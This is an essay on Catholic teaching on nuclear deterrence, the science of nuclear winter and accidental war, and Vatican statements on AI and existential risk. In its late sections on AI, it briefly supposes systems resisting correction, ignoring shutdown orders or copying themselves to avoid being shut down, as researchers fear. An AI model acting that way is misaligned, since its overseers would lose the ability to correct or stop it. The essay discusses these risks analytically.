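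Cost is the weakest of the four arguments against possession. Francis called the fortunes spent on weapons "an affront crying out to heaven", echoing the traditional Catholic list of sins that cry to heaven, which includes oppressing the poor. ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. Christian (2025), in *Holy See warns global nuclear disarmament, AI regulation 'imperative' at UN*, put world defence spending that year at close to $2.5 trillion, so nuclear weapons accounted for about four per cent of it.

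A government that gave up nuclear weapons might not spend the savings on the poor. President Eisenhower relied on them in the 1950s partly because they were cheaper than a large army, and a country that disarmed today might buy tanks instead. The argument from cost condemns wasteful possession while other people go hungry, so it applies equally to an unneeded aircraft carrier and would lose its force if nuclear weapons became very cheap.

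### Facts, principle or judgement

In a 2015 speech, Auza, then the Holy See's ambassador to the UN, asked whether Catholic teaching on nuclear weapons had evolved. He stressed continuity, saying that the Church had always called for abolition and that John Paul II had only left the door "temporarily ajar". He quoted John Paul as accepting deterrence in the "current conditions of the Cold War", but the 1982 message says only "current conditions". The added words make the permission seem to have expired automatically in 1991, though John Paul, who lived until 2005, never said that it had.

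The facts had changed since 1982. By 2017 nine states had nuclear weapons, and the Holy See was worried about regional wars and terrorists, which a balance between Washington and Moscow does little to prevent. These changes weaken the case John Paul accepted, but they do not by themselves show that possession is wrong, since a government could reply that it needs a deterrent more in a more dangerous world.

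There are also signs of a change in principle. The Vienna paper challenges the distinction between possession and use, and Francis condemned possession in Hiroshima without conditions. But the paper does not call possession evil in itself, and on the plane Francis based his objection on risk, saying that an accident or "the madness of some government leader" could destroy humanity. He would not have needed that explanation if he thought possession wrong in principle.

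Francis seems to have judged that the conditions for tolerating deterrence had not been met, and he saw no prospect that governments would meet them. He never settled whether a conditional intention to kill civilians makes deterrence wrong from the start, a question the American bishops had also left open. If the nuclear states agreed to abolish their weapons by a fixed date, under inspection, a future pope could in theory again tolerate the remaining weapons until then without contradicting any of Francis's four arguments.

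### How binding the judgement is

The Second Vatican Council's criteria for judging the weight of a papal teaching give a mixed result for this condemnation. It appears in speeches, a message and an interview, which are low-ranking types of document. Repetition adds weight, because Francis stated it in 2017, twice in 2019 and again in 2020, and his diplomats continued to state it. He spoke firmly, but he added the clearest sentence to his text at the last minute and made the request about the Catechism while talking with journalists on a flight.

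Together, these statements are ordinary papal teaching, which a Catholic may not simply ignore. Defenders of deterrence can still say, correctly, that this teaching depends on disputed facts about strategy, on which popes have no special knowledge. But John Paul II's acceptance of deterrence depends on such facts too. A Catholic who treats that acceptance as settled doctrine and Francis's condemnation as a private opinion is applying different standards to the two.

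The condemnation of possession appears in the less authoritative documents. *Fratelli Tutti*, the most authoritative document Francis wrote on the subject, uses milder language, calling the elimination of nuclear weapons an imperative. Catholics are therefore more firmly bound to work for abolition than to hold that every nuclear state is doing wrong today.

Two books edited by Drew Christiansen, a Jesuit scholar of international affairs, and Carole Sargent contain the fullest discussion of what Catholics should do with the judgement. *A World Free from Nuclear Weapons* (2020) collects speeches and testimony from the 2017 symposium. The subtitle of *Forbidden* (2023), *Receiving Pope Francis's Condemnation of Nuclear Weapons*, refers to reception, the process in Catholic theology by which believers take up a teaching and work out what it means in practice. That work was necessary because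 Francis had said nothing about the people whose jobs involve the weapons.

### Officers and governments

Catholic moralists distinguish between formal cooperation, which means sharing a wrongdoer's purpose, and material cooperation, which means helping without sharing it. Formal cooperation is never allowed, but material cooperation sometimes is, depending on how close the help is to the wrong and how serious the reason for helping is.

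One Catholic officer in the American air force might work in an underground capsule, having promised to launch missiles if she receives a valid order. Another might guard stored warheads against theft and check that they cannot go off by accident. The launch officer cannot put off deciding whether she would launch, because the air force wants her answer before it gives her the post. In the 1970s Major Harold Hering asked during his training how he could be sure that a launch order came from a sane president, and the air force discharged him.

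If the launch officer's targets include cities, she faced a moral problem long before 2017, since the Council had condemned such attacks and denied that blind obedience excuses anyone. Francis added the claim that the system she serves is wrong even in peacetime. The guard is in a much better moral position, because her work makes an accident less likely and somebody has to do it as long as the warheads exist. No pope has told Catholics in either post to resign. That seems right for the guard, but the launch officer deserves clearer advice than she has received.

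Governments face a similar question about whether to disarm alone. Benedict XVI asked for "concerted" disarmament, Francis said in Nagasaki that the response must be "joint and concerted", and in *Fratelli Tutti* he called for a "collective and concerted" response. None of these statements requires one state to give up its weapons while its rivals keep theirs. Yet if possession is immoral, it is strange to let each state continue until all the others stop, since nobody would accept that reasoning about theft.

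Possessing nuclear weapons may be wrong in the sense that the owner must give them up as fast as safety allows. Suppose a woman inherits a house and finds the cellar full of old, unstable explosives. She has no right to keep them, but she must not throw them into the street. She has to call the disposal team at once, follow its advice, and stop threatening to blow up her neighbours.

On that view, a nuclear state may take years to dismantle its arsenal and may coordinate with others, but it can stop threatening cities immediately and on its own. The prohibition treaty takes roughly this approach. A nuclear state that joins must immediately take its weapons off operational status and then destroy them under an agreed plan. In 2022 the members set a ten-year limit for this, a kind of deadline missing from the American bishops' letter.

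A state can disarm unilaterally, as South Africa did around 1990 when it dismantled the six nuclear weapons it had secretly built. But South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbour, and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, so Pakistan can learn little from its example.

### What deterrence may have prevented

The most serious objection to Francis's judgement is that he counted the dangers of nuclear weapons but not the wars they may have prevented. Sir Michael Quinlan, a Catholic who had been the senior official at Britain's defence ministry, made the case for deterrence in *Thinking About Nuclear Weapons* (2009), before Francis became pope. He argued that nobody can undo the knowledge of how to make the bomb, and that fear of nuclear war had helped to keep the great powers from fighting each other. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people, and the two atomic bombs caused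 only a tiny share of those deaths. If deterrence prevented even one war on that scale, it saved tens of millions of lives.

Abolition also has dangers. The economist Thomas Schelling warned in 2009 that in a disarmed world several governments would have plans to rebuild their weapons quickly, and the first to finish would have great power over the others. That December, an essay from the University of Notre Dame (2009) raised the questions of whether countries such as Japan would build their own bombs if they lost American protection, whether a conventional arms race would follow, and whether states with fewer nuclear weapons would aim them at cities. It argued that few ethicists had examined these questions carefully enough.

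The Vienna paper tries to answer the claim that deterrence keeps the peace, which it calls "specious". It points out that nuclear weapons have not stopped terrorists or smaller powers from attacking nuclear states, or prevented conventional war between two nuclear states, and that they helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. It also cites historians who think Japan surrendered because the Soviet Union entered the war, not because of the bombs.

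Most of this does not answer the case for deterrence. Defenders of deterrence do not claim that it stops terrorism, and the reasons for Japan's surrender concern the use of nuclear weapons against a country that had none. The example of war between nuclear states is better but ambiguous. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs. Deterrence may have failed, since they fought, or it may have worked, since India kept its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control and the war stayed small. The Cuban crisis is the paper's strongest example, since there would have been no crisis without the missiles.

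Either side of the debate over possessing nuclear weapons can also cite Ukraine. It gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded, so some people conclude that it should have kept them. But Moscow had always controlled the launch codes. And Russia's own arsenal has discouraged other countries from coming to Ukraine's defence, so deterrence has protected an aggressor.

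We can only guess how many lives nuclear deterrence saved, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without the weapons. This uncertainty does not weaken the case against possession if possession is wrong because it involves a real intention to massacre civilians. In that case, the wars it prevented cannot excuse it, as Finnis, Boyle and Grisez openly accepted. But Francis argued mainly from risk, and he should have compared what would happen without the weapons to what would happen with them, which he failed to do.

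### Leo XIV and the policy of the nuclear states

According to Cusimano Love, some defenders of deterrence hoped that Leo XIV would reverse Francis's position. In §194 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo instead rejected the "widespread yet erroneous belief" that nuclear deterrence is indispensable for security, and regretted that the prohibition treaty risks remaining merely symbolic. The passage criticizes deterrence more sharply than Francis had in his own encyclical, *Fratelli Tutti*. Like Benedict's remark, though, it corrects a belief about security, and someone could agree that deterrence is not indispensable but still think it useful.

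Leo says in §192 that just-war theory is outdated, apart from self-defence. This has a limited effect on nuclear weapons, because most nuclear states already say they keep their weapons for defence and so can claim the exception. The limit on means still counts against them, since it applies even to a country under attack. The National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* cites the Catechism's warning that the power of modern weapons "weighs very heavily" in judging whether a war would do more harm than good.

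The teaching has changed the Holy See's position. It is now a party to a treaty that forbids possession, and its diplomats no longer defend deterrence even as a temporary measure. In April 2025, Christian reported, the Holy See's UN observer asked all nations to "overcome the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and join the treaty, which then had 73 parties. Supporters of the ban value this backing. Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN in 2017, told the magazine America that the pope was giving "moral leadership".

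The condemnation has not changed the policy of any nuclear state. None has joined the treaty or announced a change in its forces because of what the popes have said. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) observed that all of them were expanding or upgrading their arsenals, and concluded that moral arguments are not enough to eliminate the weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 270 warheads in 2017 and about 600 in 2025. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads in 2021. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026, and Cusimano Love found no nuclear state negotiating disarmament that summer.

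Catholic politicians have acted much like other politicians on nuclear weapons. Joe Biden, a Catholic who attended Mass every week, kept the option of using nuclear weapons first in his government's 2022 policy review. Italy, which surrounds the Vatican, hosts American nuclear bombs at two air bases and has not signed the treaty.

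## Scientific evidence and the risk of accidental war

There has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so the popes and bishops who judged such a war relied on evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, records of weapons tests, and what physicists and doctors could infer from them. They also had to consider how a war might begin even if no government wanted one.

John XXIII raised the risk of accidental war in §111 of *Pacem in Terris*, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He found it hard to believe that anyone would dare to start a nuclear war, but he wrote that one could still begin through "some chance and unforeseen circumstance". He gave no examples, though the crisis had produced several. On 27 October 1962 an American spy plane flew into Soviet airspace because its pilot had lost his way. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet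 submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, which John cannot have known, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo until another officer talked him out of it.

In the same paragraph he conceded that the power of modern weapons does deter. But a threat cannot prevent a radar from malfunctioning, and the faster a government must be ready to retaliate, the less time it has to discover the malfunction.

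### The medical statement of 1981

In the spring of 1980 John Paul II asked Carlos Chagas, the Brazilian biologist who led the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, to gather experts on the consequences of nuclear war. According to *Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, only a few of the academy's 70 members were Catholic. Fourteen scientists met at the Vatican on 7 and 8 October 1981, including Howard Hiatt of the Harvard School of Public Health and the physicists Victor Weisskopf and Edoardo Amaldi. John Paul II passed their statement to the president of the UN General Assembly in *Letter of His Holiness John Paul II to H.E. Ismat T. Kittani* (1981).

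The scientists took their main figures from an official study of a one-megaton bomb exploding over the centre of a city of about two million people. The explosion would destroy property across 180 square kilometres, kill 250,000 people and severely injure 500,000. If the area had 18,000 hospital beds, at most 5,000 would remain relatively undamaged, enough for one in a hundred of the injured. To show what a single patient might need, the scientists described a 20-year-old man whom a Boston hospital had treated for burns after a car accident. His doctors gave him 140 litres of plasma and 147 litres of red blood cells and operated six times, but he died on the 33rd day.

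The scientists concluded that medicine could do almost nothing after a nuclear attack, so the only hope was prevention, as with an incurable epidemic. The comparison works well for medical care, but it doesn't explain how to prevent a war. A defender of deterrence could accept every figure and still argue that nuclear missiles prevent war. The scientists partly recognised this, writing that they lacked the credentials to "discuss security issues with expertise". They also wrote that they knew too little to predict many of the biological and geophysical effects.

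John Paul's covering letter overstated the scientists' warning about irreversible brain damage. They had warned of it in many of those exposed to radiation in the womb, but he wrote of such damage "in huge sectors of the population". The scientists themselves overstated the genetic risk, writing without qualification that survivors would pass genetic damage on to later generations. Long studies of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have found no clear sign of it. Neither error affects the figures for deaths and hospital beds, which are the argument's main evidence.

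That December the pope sent delegations of scientists to four of the five declared nuclear powers. Time's *Nuclear pacifists question the “just war” theory* reported that they met Ronald Reagan, Margaret Thatcher, François Mitterrand and Leonid Brezhnev on successive days. Weisskopf told AIP that the visit to Reagan lasted about 15 minutes and that the president did not ask the delegates to sit down. Reagan agreed that preventing nuclear war was extremely important, but said that the United States had to negotiate from a position of strength, which it then lacked. The French and Soviet leaders were more cordial, and Brezhnev offered to work further with the Vatican on the issue.

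### The declaration of 1982

A much larger group met in Rome on 23 and 24 September 1982. Presidents or representatives of 36 national academies of science attended, including the American and Soviet ones, and Hiatt reported "virtual unanimity" among them. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Declaration on Prevention of Nuclear War* (1982) counted some 50,000 nuclear weapons with the combined power of a million Hiroshima bombs, or about three tons of TNT for every person on earth. The group expected a major war to kill many hundreds of millions of people at once and untold millions later. They wrote that no defence could protect cities, because even one weapon that got through would cause massive destruction.

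They were more willing than the doctors of 1981 to discuss strategy. They argued that huge stockpiles, spread widely among the armed forces, made it more likely that someone would use a weapon through "accident or miscalculation" at a time of tension. They also thought that any use, however limited, would very likely escalate. They asked governments never to use nuclear weapons first and to take practical steps against accidents and irrational decisions. But they accepted that as long as the weapons existed, their sole purpose should be to deter nuclear war. This is close to the first condition the American bishops set eight months later.

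The signatories had authority on blast, fire and radiation, but little more than any other well-informed person on escalation, which depends on what frightened officials would do. Catholics who quoted the declaration did not always separate its claims about the weapons' physical effects from its claims about escalation.

In January 1983 Cardinal Franz König of Vienna and Theodore Hesburgh, the president of Notre Dame, invited religious leaders to Vienna to hear six scientists explain the declaration. The meeting resulted in Crisis Magazine's *Statement by Religious Leaders* (1983), whose signatories included an Orthodox metropolitan, the Grand Mufti of Yemen and Archbishop John Roach, who led the American bishops' conference. They said they were adding a moral and religious conviction to the scientists' findings, and that no cause could justify the death and destruction of a nuclear conflagration.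 They also treated the scientists' ignorance as evidence, saying that nations must renounce a force that "outstrips our ability to calculate its effects".

### Nuclear winter

The earlier evidence concerned blast, burns, radiation and the collapse of services. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested another effect. Black smoke from burning cities would absorb sunlight, warming the upper air and leaving the ground dark and cold. Soot that rose above the rain clouds would stay up for a long time because rain could not wash it out. In a much-discussed paper of December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues called the result nuclear winter.

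The researchers' main case was a war of 5,000 megatons, about a third of the arsenals the superpowers were expected to have in 1985. *The long term biological consequences of nuclear war*, a summary of this research, estimates that such a war could produce up to a billion tons of dust, smoke and soot and reduce sunlight to a few per cent of normal. Temperatures inland might drop to between −15°C and −25°C. Soviet scientists had reached very similar conclusions.

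The Pontifical Academy held its own meeting on nuclear winter in January 1984. John Paul II invited Sagan, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould also took part. The group warned that the cold and darkness after a nuclear war would bring suffering to countries that had stayed out of it, and might endanger the future of humanity.

In 1984, the best-known model of nuclear winter treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds, seasons or oceans to bring warmth back to the land. It also relied on guesses about how much of a city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Sagan (1983) himself wrote that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. Statewatch's *Earth* (1991) summarises a report published later in 1984 by the US National Academy of Sciences. The report found that a cooling of 20 to 25°C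 was likely in the northern hemisphere for 6 to 20 weeks, but warned that the uncertainties could vastly alter those numbers.

Better models soon predicted less cooling. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a three-dimensional model that included the heat stored in the oceans, found milder and patchier cooling and considered the most apocalyptic global outcomes very improbable. Milder cooling could still be dangerous, since a few cold nights in July can ruin a rice crop. An international study described in Malone's *Nuclear Winter* found that smoke might do more harm worldwide than the explosions, with great risks for "noncombatant and combatant countries alike". The United Nations' *Study on the Climatic and Other Global Effects of Nuclear War* (1989) agreed that a major war carried a high risk of global disruption, and concluded that the risk would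 be greatest if large northern cities were bombed in summer.

Later modelling has projected much longer cooling than the weeks or months in the early studies. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues simulated the effect of 150 million tonnes of soot using a modern climate model, and found that the world cooled by 7 or 8°C on average and was still 4°C colder after ten years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a nuclear war on this scale between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

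The least certain part of the theory is still how much soot would stay in the atmosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires in a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock's group objected that the team had assumed too little fuel on the ground. Nobody can settle this by experiment. Sagan had expected smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells to disrupt the weather across much of Asia in 1991, but it did not. The basic mechanism has held up well, but the extreme cold predicted in 1983 is doubtful. Even under Xia's estimate, nearly three billion people would survive, so her work supports fear of an enormous catastrophe more than fear of extinction.

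### From evidence to moral judgement

An estimate of deaths can show that an act is wrong only when combined with a moral principle, which in the Church's teaching was usually proportionality. The scientists had described the harm that a government would have to weigh before using nuclear weapons. This argument does not require a forecast of whether war will happen, just as someone can know that it is wrong to drive a bus full of children while drunk without knowing how many drivers will try it. In his 1981 letter, John Paul II complained that the public was growing used to the idea that nuclear war was possible "if not probable".

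The evidence also weakened confidence that the effects of nuclear weapons could be controlled. During the Council, Bishop Hannan had argued that soldiers could calculate the effects of small nuclear weapons quite precisely. That is reasonable for the blast of one warhead but much harder to believe of the smoke from a hundred burning cities, which would depend on the weather that week and on what was stored in warehouses. Nuclear winter is probably the best example of the uncontrollable effects Pius XII feared in 1954, because nobody could remove the soot once it reached the stratosphere.

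Uncertainty in the models counts against commanders who want to burn cities, because they need good reason to believe that the harm will stay within limits. They lack that reason while competent scientists disagree about whether billions would starve.

Evidence of nuclear winter changes fewer moral judgments than one might expect, because the Second Vatican Council had already condemned the destruction of cities regardless of its effect on the climate, and an attack on a fleet at sea would produce little smoke. The evidence matters most for a large attack on military targets in or near cities, which the attacker might defend under the principle of double effect. Such an attack could starve people in countries outside the war. It could also ruin the attacker's own harvests even if the enemy never fired back, so it would be hard to claim a serious prospect of success.

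The popes, the Council and the American bishops had all made their main judgements on the use of nuclear weapons before the academy's meeting in January 1984, so no Catholic teaching had to change when the estimates of cooling shrank in 1986.

Governments could also accept the science and keep their plans. *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, described a report in which the Pentagon acknowledged that a nuclear war might cause a civilization-ending freeze but saw no need to re-examine strategy. Sagan told Congress that he would have given the report a D, or perhaps a C minus, if it had been a student paper.

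### How a small yearly risk adds up

John XXIII's worry about chance concerns how often things go wrong, so assessing it requires a different kind of evidence. In one alarming case, on 9 November 1979, screens at American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. Such incidents show that an accidental war is possible, but nobody knows how to use them to estimate its probability reliably.

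The following figures are therefore an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 1 per cent each year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.99, and the chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99. Over 54 years, the time between *Pacem in Terris* and Francis's condemnation of possession, the chance of at least one accidental war is

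1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 0.42

or about 42 per cent. Over 200 years it is 87 per cent. A risk that looks small to each government in turn becomes a near certainty if every government accepts it.

This is a stronger argument against permanent deterrence than against deterrence for a limited time. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent, and disarmament and better safeguards halve it every ten years. The total risk would never exceed about 18 per cent. This is a good reason for John Paul II's condition that deterrence lead to disarmament, though he did not make this argument himself.

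If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent instead, the total over 54 years is only about 5 per cent, and it would take more than 500 years to reach 42 per cent. If an accidental nuclear war would kill 500 million people, a 1 per cent yearly chance means an expected loss of about 210 million lives over 54 years, more than three times the death toll of the Second World War. At 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is about 25 million, and someone who thinks deterrence probably prevented another world war could reasonably judge that it saved more lives than it risked. Permanent deterrence would still not be safe at the lower rate, but governments would have much more time to negotiate.

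We cannot tell from the historical record whether the yearly risk of accidental nuclear war is closer to 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and 77 years have passed without such a war. The chance of that is about 46 per cent at the higher risk and about 93 per cent at the lower, so our survival favours the lower figure by only two to one. The real risk also varies, and one week in October 1962 was probably more dangerous than some whole decades. In 2017 Francis relied on the danger of accidental detonation without giving a number, which was wise, but his readers could not judge how urgent the danger was.

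### What scientists owe the public

The scientists of 1981 based their duty to speak on what they knew. If leaders had planned for nuclear war on mistaken medical assumptions, doctors had to correct those assumptions and inform people everywhere. They warned that silence would "risk betraying ourselves and our civilization". The 1982 declaration also asked scientists to help prevent the "perversion of their achievements" and to apply their ingenuity to practical methods of arms control, such as ways to check that a rival has dismantled a missile.

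After Russia invaded Ukraine, the council of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, with colleagues, reused much of that text in *Preventing Nuclear War and War Against Civilian Populations* (2022). The statement says that scientists have a duty to "speak out" and that every discipline should make preventing war a focus of its research. It warns that keeping weapons on high alert could lead to a launch by accident or through cyber manipulation, and it lists AI among the advances that make other weapons more destructive. It also drops the sentence that had allowed nuclear weapons to deter nuclear war, and calls for a security system in which such weapons have no place.

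These texts ask scientists to report the facts and to work on remedies. None of them tells a physicist to leave a weapons laboratory, and a physicist might do this work better inside one than outside.

The Vatican did not always let its own scientists publish their findings. Bateman (2019), in *The Vatican's Nuclear Diplomacy from the Cold War to the Present*, recounts that in 1985 the academy began a report on Reagan's plan for missile defence. The Reagan administration lobbied against publication, while the Soviet foreign minister pressed the pope to criticise the plan. John Paul did not want to seem to support a Soviet cause, so he made sure the report never appeared. His caution is understandable, but it fits badly with a duty to inform the public, and the episode is relevant when the Vatican presents the academy's findings as independent advice.

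### Military AI and miscalculation

At the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in New York at the end of April 2026, the Holy See expressed particular concern about AI in nuclear decision-making. According to Abouna's *Holy See warns nuclear deterrence heightens global risk* (2026), its delegation argued that these systems leave people less time to deliberate in a crisis, increase "the risk of miscalculation" and obscure the moral weight of the choice. The delegation also raised the modernisation of arsenals and renewed reliance on deterrence. Nobel laureates and Catholic prelates gave a similar warning in July. Catholic World Report's *Holy See warns UN nuclear ban conference of rising ‘culture of power’* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Holy See had returned to the subject at a UN conference on the prohibition treaty.

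A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less from a submarine offshore. Software that compared radar and satellite data in seconds could give a president more of that time to think. But if each side expects the other to act faster, both may use the time saved to launch sooner.

An episode from 26 September 1983 supports the Holy See's concern. A new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. An AI trained to recognise an attack would have no real nuclear attack to learn from, so its confidence in such a case would be weak evidence that an attack was under way. An officer with two minutes left might still defer to it.

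In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Petrov's case shows that this is not enough, because a president could make the final decision alone but base it on a false warning from an AI.

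## AI catastrophe in Vatican documents and papal statements

If a president fired missiles because of a false warning from an AI, the result would be a nuclear war, which Church teaching already addresses. AI might also threaten humanity's survival without nuclear weapons, for example if people lost control of it. The Vatican has said little about this possibility, and its clearest statement is a single paragraph from January 2025. Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, published sixteen months later, does not discuss extinction, though several passages come close to doing so.

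### Francis in 2024

Francis's message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024 was about artificial intelligence. Near the beginning he wrote that scientific advances put a vast range of options in human hands, including some that "may pose a risk to our survival". He was referring to technology in general, and readers of his other work would think first of nuclear weapons and climate change. He did not say that AI was one of the dangerous options, but he almost certainly meant to include it, since the message was about AI.

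Most of the message deals with harms that had already begun or seemed near. Francis imagined software deciding who gets a mortgage, a job or political asylum, and he worried about surveillance, disinformation and autonomous weapons. He asked governments to agree on a binding treaty to regulate the development and use of AI. He also warned that by trying to control everything through technology, "we risk losing control over ourselves". He meant self-control, which is a different problem from an AI system ignoring an engineer's order to shut down, and her self-discipline would not solve that problem.

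In June 2024, Pope Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit, the annual meeting of seven large industrial democracies. He told the leaders that nuclear fusion could supply clean energy or reduce the planet to ashes, and that AI was a still more complex tool. He said that a knife is under the control of the person holding it, whereas an AI system can adapt to its task and, if people design it that way, make choices independently of them to reach its goal.

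Researchers who worry about loss of control start from the same observation, and they add that a system that chooses its own means may choose one its owners would have forbidden, such as copying itself to avoid a shutdown. Francis did not go that far. He asked for human control over the choices of AI programs because human dignity depends on it, and he thought people would have no hope if they had to depend on the choices of machines. His concern was how people would live, not whether they would survive. But irreversible dependence on machines would be an existential catastrophe even if no one died, so Francis came closer to discussing existential risk than his wording suggests.

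### The paragraph on existential risk

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) names the idea outright. Three of its 117 paragraphs, §§101–103, concern the survival of humanity, and they come at the end of a part on warfare. The paragraphs just before them are about remote-controlled and autonomous weapons, which the two Vatican offices that issued the note feared could start an arms race with "catastrophic consequences for human rights". Then, in §101, they wrote about catastrophe on a larger scale. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

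1. Some machines can kill with precision on their own, and it is "a small step" from these to machines capable of destruction on a large scale.
2. Some AI researchers therefore fear an "existential risk", because the technology might act in ways that threaten the survival of entire regions or of humanity.
3. This danger "demands serious attention".
4. It belongs with an older concern about technologies that give war an uncontrollable power over innocent civilians, so the Second Vatican Council's call for a new attitude to war is "more urgent than ever".

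Few researchers come to fear extinction from AI by the route described at the start. In May 2023, several hundred of them, along with the heads of the leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the signatories worried less about increasingly destructive drones than about a very capable system with no weapons that might pursue a goal its makers did not intend and resist correction. A company could build such a system for civilian work, such as chemistry or writing software.

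The account of existential risk is also too broad. A disaster that wiped out an entire region would still leave most of humanity alive.

The Vatican offices attributed the fear to "some AI researchers", but they then called it "this danger" and said themselves that it demands serious attention. They did not say how likely it was. The phrase they quoted about uncontrollable power comes from §258 of *Fratelli Tutti*, where Francis was discussing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as well as newer technologies. So the Vatican had connected AI with its nuclear teaching well before Leo made the comparison in May 2026.

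Treating the risk as a matter of war leaves out accidents. The Council's call was about how to evaluate war, and a company that loses control of a commercial system in peacetime is not waging war. This framing also leaves out a virus that leaks from a laboratory before anyone has decided to use it.

### Why the note ranks misuse higher

§102 counts this danger among AI's "theoretical risks". The offices wrote that these deserve attention, but that the "more immediate and pressing concern" is that people with malicious intentions might misuse the technology. Past atrocities show what people do with power, even though nobody can predict what AI will be able to do.

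This argument is respectable, since there is far better evidence that human beings commit massacres than that machines will. But ranking the two dangers by certainty alone leaves out their size. Suppose one misuse of AI is certain to kill 10,000 people, while the chance of extinction is only one in a thousand. The misuse is more immediate, but a one in a thousand chance of losing 8.3 billion people amounts to an average loss of 8.3 million, not counting the generations who would never be born. "Immediate" and "pressing" mean different things, and the offices joined them without explaining why the nearer danger should also take priority.

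The ranking also depends on separating misuse from existential risk, though the two can overlap. A small group that used AI to design an extremely contagious and lethal virus would be misusing AI in the way §102 describes, and could threaten everyone alive.

The Vatican offices supported their ranking by calling AI "an extension of human power", like any tool. But seven months earlier, Francis had told the G7 that AI differs from simple tools because it can make choices independently of its user. The note itself says in §3 that AI can "make certain choices autonomously" and find solutions its programmers did not foresee. If that is true, even a well-meaning user could end up with a result that nobody wanted.

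The following paragraph, §103, begins with a line from a prayer of John Paul II in October 2000, that humanity can now turn the world into a garden or reduce it to a pile of rubble. The offices concluded that, to keep humanity from destroying itself, people must firmly oppose every use of technology that "inherently" threatens life and dignity. The word "inherently" narrows this considerably. It covers a nerve agent, which threatens life by its nature, but not a general-purpose AI system, even one that might one day escape its owners' control. The practical advice that follows is mainly about the military and calls for the highest level of ethical scrutiny for AI in armaments.

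### Superintelligence as an idol

Section 9 of the note defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. Some people expect AGI to become a "superintelligence" that surpasses humans. Others fear that these possibilities, "even if hypothetical", could one day "eclipse the human person". A footnote describes the disagreement as a dispute about human nature, between people who want technology to overcome the limits of the body and people who expect it to change humanity into something else.

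§104 returns to AGI, in a part on AI and God, where the danger is idolatry. People who have lost touch with God may look to AI for meaning, and would end up worshipping their own work. The offices thought AI was unfit for worship, describing it as "a pale reflection of humanity" that can perform tasks but does not think.

The note discusses existential risk under the heading of war and superintelligence under the heading of religion, and never connects them. Yet most of the researchers it mentions are afraid because they expect superintelligence. The philosophical claim that AI does not really think is no reassurance, because safety depends on what a system can do and whether people can stop it. A virus can be dangerous without thinking, and a chess program can beat every human player whether or not it understands chess.

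One sentence in §104 comes close. The note says that in some cases humanity is "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines. That could describe a slow loss of control, in which companies and governments hand over one decision after another because the machines are faster, until nobody can take them back. But the note turns immediately to the hopes of scientists and futurists and then to worship.

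### What a Catholic owes the note

*Antiqua et Nova* shares in Francis's ordinary teaching because he approved it, but how much authority that gives §101 depends on what the paragraph asserts. It reports some researchers' fear of human extinction from AI and says the danger deserves serious attention. A Catholic can therefore examine the evidence and conclude that extinction is very unlikely without contradicting §101, but refusing to examine it because the idea sounds like science fiction is harder to excuse.

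The approval does not make the ranking in §102 binding in the way a moral principle is. Whether misuse is the more pressing concern depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them, and both change from year to year. By late October 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) described "growing alarm inside the AI industry". A prudential judgement from January 2025 may need revising in light of that alarm.

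### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo's encyclical of May 2026 carries more authority than the note. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary on the encyclical, describes this as a leap from a document of two Vatican departments to one with "the full magisterial weight of social teaching". But the encyclical says less than the note about humanity's survival, and it does not discuss the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. It comes closest in four paragraphs.

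In §98 Leo acknowledges that the inner workings of AI are still largely unknown. Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers improve, not by writing the rules it follows. Afterwards they can read every number but cannot say why the system gave a particular answer. Nobody can yet examine a frontier system and be sure it would obey an order to stop.

He allows in §106 that a slower pace of development may be right. Like John Paul II's acceptance of deterrence, this judgement depends on circumstances, and it sets no speed or deadline. A Catholic executive who wants to delay a new model can still cite an encyclical in her support, and colleagues who share her faith cannot simply dismiss delay as fear of progress.

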